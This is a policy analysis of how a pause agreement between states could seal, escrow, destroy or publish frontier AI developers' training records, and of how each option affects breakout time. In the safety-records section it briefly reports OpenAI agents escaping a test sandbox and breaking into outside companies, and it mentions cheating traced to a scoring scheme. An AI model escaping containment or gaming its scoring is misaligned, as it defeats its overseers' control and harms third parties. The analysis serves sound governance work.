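# Sealing, escrowing or destroying frontier AI training records under a pause agreement

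## What a pause would stop, and what records the developers hold

A pause agreement is an agreement between states to stop training AI models above a set limit until agreed conditions are met. No such agreement exists. If states signed one, the companies that build the largest models would halt their training runs but would still have their training records, which include code, settings, instructions for starting a run, accounts of what went wrong in earlier runs, and the results of past experiments. A company that kept these records could resume training quickly after the pause ended, in secret during the pause, or openly as soon as its government withdrew. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether developers may keep the records under lock, must hand them to an international custodian, or must erase them.

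### How a training run works

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, the weights, and training is the process that sets them. Developers start from random values and feed the model text in small pieces, or tokens. At each point the model produces a guess at the next token, and a measure of error, the loss, falls as the guesses improve. After each batch of text a program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

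new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Real runs use refinements of this rule, but the learning rate matters in all of them. A rate that is too low wastes weeks of computing, and one that is too high can make the loss rise sharply, which engineers call divergence.

This first stage is pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes it from a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to favour what scored well.

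No single chip could do this arithmetic in a reasonable time, so thousands work on one model together and exchange results at every step. One faulty chip can stall the rest, so the software periodically saves the state of the run as a checkpoint. Engineers often have to go back to the last good checkpoint because something has broken. In *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (2026), Foreman, Nichols and colleagues conclude from their AuroraGPT project that at scale "failure is the default".

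### What a pause would forbid, and why the question is live

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A pause agreement can set its limit in FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 and restrict some research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not restrict that second stage of training. Whatever the measure, a limit on training restricts how chips are used and does not by itself cover documents on a company's server.

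In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Their statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes the competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but proposed laws to limit the speed of development. He had earlier urged coordination with China. Amodei also postponed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model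 over safety concerns* (2026), he considers even that delay substantial, because US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, described a lack of trust between the two governments just before their officials met to discuss AI in September. A halt of several years between governments that expect each other to cheat raises a question about training records that a six-week delay does not, because after six weeks the same team resumes the work.

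### The kinds of training record

Developers guard their training records, so few are public. One full example, now old, is the logbook of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that Meta built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta released the logbook in 2022. Its 114 pages record the work of the on-call engineers who kept the run going, as Lockwood notes in a technical summary of the model. The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the draft by Scher and colleagues would subject it to monitoring but not ban it. Lockwood calculates that the job was up for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time, though this figure is based on the best speed the chips reached and may overstate the losses. Still, *OPT*, Meta's paper on the model (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months, an estimated 70 or more automatic ones,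 and more than 100 machines taken out of service.

The table sets out six kinds of record by what a competent team would face without them.

| Record | What it holds | What a team must do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook | Steps for starting, watching and repairing a run | Invent procedures while the chips stand idle |
| Postmortem | One failure, its cause and its fix | Meet the same failure and diagnose it afresh |
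| Configuration | Model size, data mixture, learning schedule, hardware layout | Search for workable settings through trial runs |
| Training code | Programs that spread the work over many chips; tasks and scoring for reinforcement learning | Write its own or adapt public code |
| Experiment logs | Results of trials, failures included | Repeat the dead ends |
| Safety records | Evaluations and incident reports | Resume without knowing how earlier models misbehaved |

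A runbook matters most when a run fails and the person who understands the system is unavailable. The OPT paper describes one recovery procedure, in which the team paused the run, ran diagnostic tests on the machines, isolated those that failed and resumed from the last checkpoint. Any competent group could work out those steps, but 992 expensive chips would sit idle while it did. Much of this knowledge is now public. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government research centre, teaches it to people who know supercomputers but not language models, with "do-this-not-that" advice from runs on its own machines. Foreman and colleagues describe separate layers of recovery for the whole job, the single machine and the single process. Confiscating a runbook would therefore deprive a developer only of what outsiders have not already published, which presumably concerns its own chips and software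 at the largest scale.

Postmortems record what a team learned from a failure. During the OPT run the loss diverged repeatedly. The engineers noticed that when it did, a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from vanishing crashed to zero and the signals in the model's final layer spiked. Their remedy was to go back to a checkpoint where the scaling factor was still at 1.0 or above, lower the learning rate and continue. Another team that has this record can act at the first warning. A more recent case suggests that some of these lessons are becoming quicker to relearn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where the company would have expected two to three days of work.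 But Claude could reproduce that fault at will. Some faults appear only weeks into a full-size run, and reproducing them would take another such run, which a pause would forbid.

The configuration is the shortest record. OPT-175B's main settings fit on one line: 96 layers, 96 attention heads (the units that relate one token to others), an internal width of 12,288 numbers, a learning rate of 1.2 × 10^-4 and batches of two million tokens. Finding such settings may take a long search. Meta also trained smaller versions, and their learning rates fall as the models grow, from 6 × 10^-4 for the smallest to 0.8 × 10^-4 at 66 billion weights. The rate for the largest model is higher again, so nobody could have predicted it from the trend. The team then had to lower that rate mid-run to keep the loss from diverging. Anyone with only the original configuration would have had the same problem, so a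 configuration is much more useful with the log of its training run.

Good training code lets a developer get more work out of the same chips. Meta's software reached up to 147 trillion operations a second on each chip, and a rival whose code ran at half that speed would need twice the chips or twice the time. Meta published its code, and OPT relied in part on Megatron-LM, a public code base, so here too the private record is valuable only to the extent that it is better than the best public substitute. AI has also made code easier to replace than it was in 2022. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. A developer that erased its training code but kept a capable model could probably have the model rewrite much of it, though the developer would have to test the result at scale, which the pause would not allow.

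Experiment logs are the bulkiest record and the hardest to reconstruct from outside, because published work mostly covers what succeeded. The OPT team tried switching to a simpler method of updating the weights, saw progress stall and switched back. It also dropped parts of its text collection that seemed to raise the risk of instability in tests on a model of 1.3 billion weights. Another team that had these findings could skip those trials. Results from small trials do not always carry over to large runs, a limitation the OPT-175B developers listed in the programme for their talk at @Scale, an engineering conference. The most valuable entries are therefore those from runs close to full size. Choussat and Khoja (2026) observe in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that AI companies constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs to track the use of their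 chips and archive research, and they want inspectors to read these logs.

Safety records mainly help a developer decide whether to build a larger model, and are of little help in building it. They include evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how it behaves under test, and incident reports. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive said the breach forced it to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A thorough report on such a case would cover what the agents had permission to do, which barrier failed and who noticed. Some safety records could help with training too, since a report that traces cheating to a particular scoring scheme also describes the scheme.

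### Weights, papers and memory

Training records are distinct from the weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the finished model and adapt it, but the weights don't show how the developer trained it. Meta AI wrote of releasing its notes and full logbook as well as its weights and code, in the hope that these would help newcomers to the field. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants a verified slowdown between the US and China, draws the same distinction for another purpose. One of its members told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Checkpoints belong with the weights, because a developer that kept one could continue an interrupted run from it. A strong model's weights can also substitute for some missing records, as the debugging case at Anthropic indicates.

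Published papers cover some of the same ground in much less detail. Zhang and colleagues refer readers to the logbook for the exact mid-run changes. The handbook *ML Engineering* (2024) ranks logbooks among the best sources on handling instabilities and choosing settings, and the public logbooks it lists date from 2021 to 2023. Frontier developers have since disclosed little of the kind; Kaplan says that they rarely share even a curve of pretraining loss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of its most informative evidence because Anthropic, which had invited the nonprofit evaluator in, redacted it as information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions suggest that a developer's unpublished knowledge is worth something to its rivals, although the material may not have been training records and companies have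 good reason to err on the side of secrecy.

Staff also hold knowledge in memory. Some of it is tacit, meaning skill that documents do not convey, such as a sense of which fluctuations in a loss curve will pass. Choussat and Khoja argue that information about model development already flows freely within and between companies as employees change jobs, publish and post breakthroughs on internal message boards. If they are right, an agreement that covered only files would leave a good deal of know-how in circulation.

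### Three options and three tests

Sealing means leaving the records with their owner, locked and monitored so that others can tell if anyone opens them. Escrow means giving the records, or the keys to them, to a custodian who releases them only under agreed conditions. Destruction means erasing all declared copies, with or without outside witnesses. An agreement could combine these, for instance by sealing safety records and erasing configurations.

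One test of each option is how it affects breakout time, the time a party that abandons the agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. A longer breakout time gives other states longer to respond, though their response time also depends on how fast they could resume training themselves. The other test is recovery, meaning how long a party that has kept to the agreement would need to resume frontier training, and whether it could do so safely, with its knowledge of past failures intact. The two tests conflict because a runbook that shortens an authorised restart also shortens a breakout.

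The third test is whether other parties can check that a developer has declared every copy of its records and has locked, surrendered or erased them. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden data centres by comparing chip makers' sales with declared computing power and by examining satellite images and electricity use, but these methods would not reveal a second copy of a 114-page logbook.

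## What published pause proposals say about existing know-how

The most detailed draft of a pause agreement has no rule on the training records that developers already hold. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff expect a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They want a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. The draft's fifteen articles regulate chips, chip factories, training runs, research and researchers, but none of these subjects clearly covers a developer's old runbooks and logs. Of the other published plans, one would make nearly all such knowledge public, and another would erase the strongest models built with it.

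### Code, research and people in the MIRI draft

The draft comes closest to covering records in its rules for new runs. A developer that wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to give the agreement's technical body a report with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. They could read the code and data under supervision but could not take any data or storage device away.

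This reporting duty would miss the most sensitive code. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, so nobody would report them, and inspectors would see the code behind the strongest existing models only if its owner reused it for a smaller run. A developer could keep that code on a server, along with its runbooks and experiment logs, without breaking any article of the agreement.

The omission also weakens the draft's checks on training code. Inspectors would compare the code for each monitored run with a whitelist of permitted techniques, and Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. But a developer might have found the method before the agreement and kept it in its logs. Without an inventory of what each developer knew when the agreement took effect, inspectors could not tell an old discovery from a new one. Such private methods could give a developer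 a large advantage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer whose private methods were two years ahead of the public ones would get the same capability from a legal run of 10^24 FLOP as others would get from 9 × 10^24. The whitelist would prevent this only if inspectors recognised the method, and they would not check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

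A similar treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article IV of the treaty, a developer planning a run in the monitored range must give an international agency all its training code. The run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice. The agency keeps what it learns about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas the technical body in the MIRI draft passes everything it receives to the US and Chinese governments. The book's version is therefore a limited form of escrow, and a company afraid of losing its methods to a foreign rival would presumably prefer it. It has the same gap as the MIRI draft, though, because it applies only to proposed runs.

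Both texts also ban research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on the size of runs would otherwise become less effective as methods improved. Their draft bars states from sharing banned research, including by teaching or publishing it. Article VIII of the book's treaty has the same rule and extends the restrictions to AI research outside machine learning. A company would probably breach these rules by publishing its experiment logs during the pause or selling them abroad, but not by keeping them. This is uncertain because both texts treat research as an activity, and neither settles whether results from before the agreement count. Runbooks are even harder to classify, because a procedure for restarting a failed job hardly looks like research, but the MIRI draft's definition of the methods used to create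 frontier models includes ways of spreading work over many chips.

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent that could apply to existing training records, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act restricted all data on the manufacture of atomic weapons, whoever produced it, until officials decided that a particular item was safe to release. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A private company's files can fall under the rule even if no official has ever seen them. The rule's constitutionality is unsettled because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, which planned to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could consider it. An AI agreement that copied the rule could restrict existing training records from its first day, based on their content. Scher and colleagues use the precedent for a narrower purpose, to justify an office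 that would decide which research is off limits.

Published pause proposals pay more attention to people than to records. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require each state to know its researchers in neighbouring fields. It suggests interviewing people who used to do restricted work, tracking where they are employed and placing auditors in organisations that once did AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people are involved. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, has put the number of people he would trust with a very large computing budget at under 150. The draft's model for keeping such people away from restricted work is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave Soviet nuclear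 scientists peaceful work.

Two other provisions could extend to records with little redrafting. One requires each state to build secure infrastructure for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries, for which Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the US Department of Energy's procedures for sensitive data. A state could store old training logs there too. The other requires a state that wants to withdraw to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The only example the draft gives of these assets is chipmaking equipment. A lawyer could argue that a full set of training records also qualifies, since the stated aim is to leave the departing state unable to train dangerous systems. But a government with a year to prepare would copy its files before handing them over.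 The drafters probably did not have documents in mind, since the draft sets out how to certify the destruction of broken chips but has no equivalent for documents.

The proposals concentrate on hardware because software and know-how are harder to control. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (2026) calls software much harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is a challenge "when relevant know-how is already distributed in the private sector". Even the confidence-building stage they imagine before the agreement, in which the two governments would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, leaves out weights and algorithms.

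They also defend leaving chips in place. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but they consider monitoring sufficient and want people to keep using existing AI. This argument is weaker for training records, because chips can keep serving customers during a pause, while a runbook for a prohibited run has little lawful use until the pause ends. Some training code would still be useful for smaller runs, and safety researchers would want the incident reports, but the owner would lose very little if the rest were locked up.

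### Plan A and the case for publishing

The AI Futures Project takes the opposite approach in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios first reported in July 2026. The US and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030, when the AI Futures Project otherwise expects it, to 2040. They stop large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, but training otherwise continues under joint limits, so the plan as a whole is a slowdown and would not meet the definition of a pause agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, told Rodriguez and Cox that its first principle is to buy time and its second is "total research transparency".

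Under total research transparency, nearly all the code, documentation and experimental results of every frontier project become public almost at once. The weights, much of the training data and some of the settings stay inside guarded data centres, where no person can read them directly. Everything else goes into a second database, and anyone may request items from it. To stop thieves from smuggling out the weights, the data centre limits outgoing traffic to about one megabyte a second and publishes a copy of whatever leaves. At that rate, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take nearly twelve days to leave, while the text of a 114-page logbook would take less than a second. The limit therefore protects weights but not records, which the planners want to release anyway.

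They compare this regime with three others. All four have to let each government check the other without trusting it, protect model weights from foreign intelligence services and keep advanced models available to the public.

| Regime | Who sees the research | New training runs | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public, almost immediately | Yes | About 67% |
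| Filtered transparency | Researchers and US and Chinese auditors inside a secure site; outsiders get redacted reports | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | Yes | About 14% |
| Full shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | No estimate |

The planners describe these percentages as very rough and say they are not security experts. The first figure is below 100 per cent because some progress consists of huge datasets, libraries of reinforcement learning tasks and software designed around particular chips, which spread more slowly than ideas such as a new model architecture. The third figure is as low as 14 per cent only because the staff are confined. Under filtered transparency staff come and go, and the planners expect most leaks to happen through what staff remember, since people can often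 memorise an algorithmic advance. If the planners are right, sealing documents while letting staff change jobs will hold back mainly what is too long or too detailed to remember, such as code and logs.

The last row, shutdown, matters most for a pause agreement because it is the regime closest to a pause. The planners regard protecting algorithmic secrets as irrelevant in a shutdown because nobody would be discovering new ones. But developers would still have the secrets they already knew, and shutdown is the one regime for which the planners did not ask what should happen to that know-how.

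One pause proposal recommends total transparency, even though it would help covert projects, on the grounds that bad regulation is the greater danger. Officials would have to decide which training methods to permit, and if research stayed secret, the only experts with current knowledge would be employees of the regulated companies. Publication would let academics and rival companies find errors in a developer's safety argument. It would also make it harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model, and it would reduce the incentive to race, since competitors would immediately share any advantage. The proposal also argues that developers probably could not keep algorithms from a determined state, and recommends slowing the discovery of new ones instead.

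An evaluator at METR made a related case for open records on the blog Planned Obsolescence after leading a study of risks at several AI companies. METR's staff had to show in advance how each question related to the danger of models acting against their developers' wishes. They could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail, and the companies redacted the answers they gave. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material. The evaluator argues that open records would have let outside scientists look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about, but admits that the policy would nearly wipe out the companies' very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the United States' lead over China. The evaluator expects that governments will probably have to settle for third-party audits.

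In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter objected that publication would be dangerous, fearing that researchers would find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for disclosure, and Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks, though he was open to a stricter plan if there were political will for it. Another participant asked how a deal could survive once both governments knew an efficient method and each could run it in secret. Escrow raises the same question if the custodian lets both governments read the records, because each would then learn the other's best methods.

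Tom Davidson, cited in a list of research suggestions for *Plan A*, criticises the scenario for a different reason. *Plan A* lets the stock of chips grow while regulation prevents their use for the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, states could quickly start using them for that research. Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder". If the training records were also public, every state with enough chips would have the instructions, and the states furthest behind would gain most.

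Unlike sealing, escrow or destruction, publishing training records would remove the need for inspectors to hunt for undeclared copies, because a secret copy of a public document is worthless. Inspectors would still have to worry about records that a developer had never published, and a company would be most tempted to hold back its best ones.

The case for publishing records is weaker under a pause than under Plan A. Much of it assumes that training continues, so that regulators have new runs to judge and companies have a race to abandon. A halt would remove most of those benefits, but the records would still help a covert project. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a government could later open sealed records. Safety records are the exception, since they would help outsiders decide when training could safely resume and would give a covert project little help. The benefits that Planned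 Obsolescence describes come mostly from such records, although its author would like the training records published too.

### Destroying the strongest models

A third position appeared in a September 2026 essay, written quickly so that it would come out before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The essay takes its method from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. It proposes that permitted models be weak enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from them to dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or that can help someone carry out a biological weapons attack.

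The margin has to be wide because nobody can confidently estimate breakout time for AI. The essayist would rather plan for three years and find it was one than plan for one year and find it was four months. The essayist estimates that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at current rates, so freezing development where it stood would not be enough. The essayist would therefore destroy at least the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, arguing that strong models speed up research on their successors.

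The essay estimates that the best models whose weights anyone can download are six to eight months behind the leaders. By that estimate, destroying every private model would set developers back by less than a year, and limits on chips would have to supply the rest of the margin. The essay treats erasing weights and limiting chips as partly interchangeable, so a pause could permit a stronger model if it allowed each party fewer chips.

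Much of this reasoning about weights also applies to records. Records speed up work on the next model too, and destroying them would likewise set a developer back only so far, because it could still start from the best public code and handbooks. More importantly, a developer that erased a model but kept its data, code, configuration and logs could train the model again with fewer mistakes, needing only the chips and time for one run. An agreement that destroyed weights to lengthen breakout time but left the records alone would lose much of that gain as soon as a party broke away.

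The essayist favours destroying weights partly because they are in few places. Customers send requests to servers that OpenAI or Anthropic controls and never receive the model itself. This argument does not apply to training records, which are small files that many employees have used and partly remember. A state that secretly rebuilt a destroyed model would also need a very large training run, which others might detect from its chips and electricity use, whereas writing down a remembered configuration leaves no such trace.

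The essay's rule for leaks also conflicts with Plan A. Under that rule, if someone released a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the supervising authority should consider destroying the strongest permitted model and falling back to a weaker one. Publishing the leading developers' private records would release many such methods at once. A 20 per cent gain lets the same chips do a fifth more work, so the authority would have to cut each party's allowance by about a sixth to keep effective computing power unchanged. A government that expected to publish its developers' records would have to account for the published methods when setting limits on chips and models.

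Destroying records would also set a developer back more at the end of a pause than destroying weights would. With its records intact, a developer could replace an erased model by paying for another training run, and by then it would probably want to train a better model anyway. If a postmortem were destroyed, the developer could repeat the failure it described.

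## How records change breakout time and restart time

A government that wants its rival's training records locked up or erased assumes that the records hold know-how a cheat would need, that a cheat would be slower without them, and that slowing a cheat would make the pause safer. The first assumption is sound, although estimates of the know-how's value differ enormously. The second is only partly true, because people and AI models could rebuild some of what the records contained. The third can fail, because erasing records also slows any government that would respond to a breach by resuming its own training.

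### What a better recipe is worth when chips are scarce

Under an agreement that limits chips, a good recipe (the model design, data mixture, settings and procedures) makes up for some of the missing hardware.

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about two years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts. They accept such clusters partly because a two-year run is impractical. But the calculation doesn't account for better training methods. For example, at the draft's rate of threefold improvement a year, a two-year lead in methods would make training nine times as efficient, so 16 chips could do in 81 days what would take a team with public methods two years.

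Threefold is probably too low for current models, because the data behind it end in 2023 and mostly concern pretraining. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated the yearly fall at about sixfold, and describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

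*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the same MIRI team that wrote the draft agreement, gives a much higher figure. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pretraining. For each level of capability, the analyst tracked the smallest amount of computing used so far to reach it. That amount fell 16-fold a year at the median across levels, and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average. The analyst expected roughly 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. One reader objected in the paper's discussion that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. The reader argued that their developers used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any successor looks like a breakthrough. Without those two models, the reader expected results similar to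 earlier work.

The catch-up rate is arguably the right one for a cheater that only wants to match a level the leaders have already reached. But some of the catch-up gain probably comes from training on the answers of stronger models, which requires no private records.

Anthropic's recent disclosures also suggest that training recipes matter a great deal. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying chips. *Plan A* proposes publishing algorithms on the assumption that inspectors will watch every cluster large enough to exploit them, but smaller clusters could be enough if frontier models need less computing than outsiders thought.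 Another participant replied that the strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. Suppose a state hides 1,000 H100s and runs them at half speed. With the leaders' present recipe, it would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 3.2 years. The table shows how long the same result would take if the state had lost the recipe and had to use public methods eight months older. Eight months is the upper end of the gap that the essay on breakout time gives for downloadable models.

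| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Value of an eight-month lead | Value of a two-year lead | Years for 1,000 H100s without the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 9 times | 6.7 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 3.3 times | 36 times | 10.6 |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 7.4 times | 400 times | 23.6 |

These numbers exaggerate the value of the records because they assume the state never recovers any of the lost methods. Even so, the covert run takes twice as long on the lowest estimate.

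Another reason to discount them is that many improvements make a big difference only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A real case is the Transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A recipe that a company tuned for its largest runs would therefore lose some of its value on 16 chips in a basement, but it would keep nearly all of it for a state that openly left the agreement and took over its own declared data centres. Frontier records therefore matter most in an open breakout.

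The value also varies by type of record. Runbooks and postmortems mostly save lost time. Meta's OPT-175B job was up for 52 to 59 per cent of its two months, so perfect operations would have finished the work at most 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast (again an illustration). That limit does not apply where a postmortem prevents a failure that would have ruined the run. Nor does it apply to efficiency gains that build up year after year, which are recorded in configurations, training code and experiment logs. Even so, a configuration may contain less private information than its owner believes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* describes the field's settings for Transformers as always roughly optimal, apart from one mistake in how developers scaled up their models, which they corrected only in 2022. But that correction fits on a single line of a configuration file, and it gave a large advantage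 to whoever knew it first.

### What staff remember and what AI models could rediscover

Erasing the files would leave the staff's knowledge intact. In the best-known study of this problem, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. They concluded from the history of the weapons' spread and the recollections of designers that design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working with those who already have it. If design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, a state that wanted nuclear weapons again would partly have to reinvent them, even though the physics is in textbooks. They thought a ban on testing could also erode the skill.

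For AI, the argument implies that the effect of erasing records depends on how long the pause has lasted. In the first year or two, the people who ran the last big training runs would still be around, and they could repeat the work without their notes, though more slowly. After fifteen years, many would have retired or forgotten the details. Documents would matter much more by then, although a new team might struggle to use them without anyone to explain them. In a halt lasting decades, such as the one the MIRI draft foresees, erasing records on the first day would therefore give little protection against an early breakout and more against a late one.

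The comparison with weapons is limited because, under the MIRI draft, developers could still train models below 10^24 FLOP. Engineers would keep practising many of their skills on these smaller systems, but they would lose experience with faults that appear only at full scale.

AI models could also help to rebuild lost know-how, and the draft would let people keep using existing ones. Anthropic reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. The benchmark supplies the original code and data, which a developer that had erased its records would lack. As a broader sign, Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR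 adds that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

How much of that speed would survive in a secret project depends on how much of it comes from AI and how much from chips. METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a formula in which both inputs matter:

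software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

Researchers, human or artificial, propose ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests, so neither is much use without the other. Under one illustrative formula, a secret team with a hundredth of a frontier company's chips for experiments would need about 43 times the company's labour to progress at the same pace. Under the same formula, a company would need about 3.5 times its current labour to double its pace with the same chips. The help that AI currently gives Anthropic's researchers would therefore not come close to making up for a hundredfold shortage of chips.

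A state that had signed the agreement could get around part of this shortage by using its declared data centres, which would still be running existing models for customers. It could put many copies of those models to work on research and save its hidden chips for the tests. Scher and colleagues concede that checking what an existing model is working on would be much harder than spotting a new training run. In 2025 they thought that models were not yet capable enough for this to matter much, but they warned that an AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on use as well as on training. The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that such an AI is close or already exists.

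Rebuilding a training recipe is easier than inventing it, because former staff remember which ideas worked and can skip most of the search. Nobody appears to have measured how long a competent team with current models would need to recover a frontier recipe after losing every file. Months seem more likely than years, at least early in a pause.

### Gan's model of the response window

Whether a few months' delay makes a pause safer depends on what other governments can do with the time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers the only formal treatment that bears closely on the question. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that pause together, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower may cheat by resuming research in secret. Its catch-up time is how long it then needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The leader answers a cheat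 by restarting its own programme, which takes time as well, so

response window = rival's catch-up time − own restart time

If the leader discovers the breach within the window, it can be training again before the follower overtakes it.

The follower's progress has two sources:

follower's speed = own research + δ × remaining gap

The second term is diffusion, meaning know-how that reaches the follower from the leader through papers, staff and leaks. In Gan's example it closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month (that share is δ) and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. It fades as the gap closes, and the follower then has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

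T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × initial gap / own research speed

This is why a follower only six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The follower's 12-month catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and that their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows more slowly, doubling every year. A follower that begins cheating later starts from the same level but moves faster, so its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout.

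Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to comply. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country whose breakout goes unanswered gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in a race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection within the window reaches about 32 per cent. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to achieve that:

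monitoring needed = 0.383 / response window

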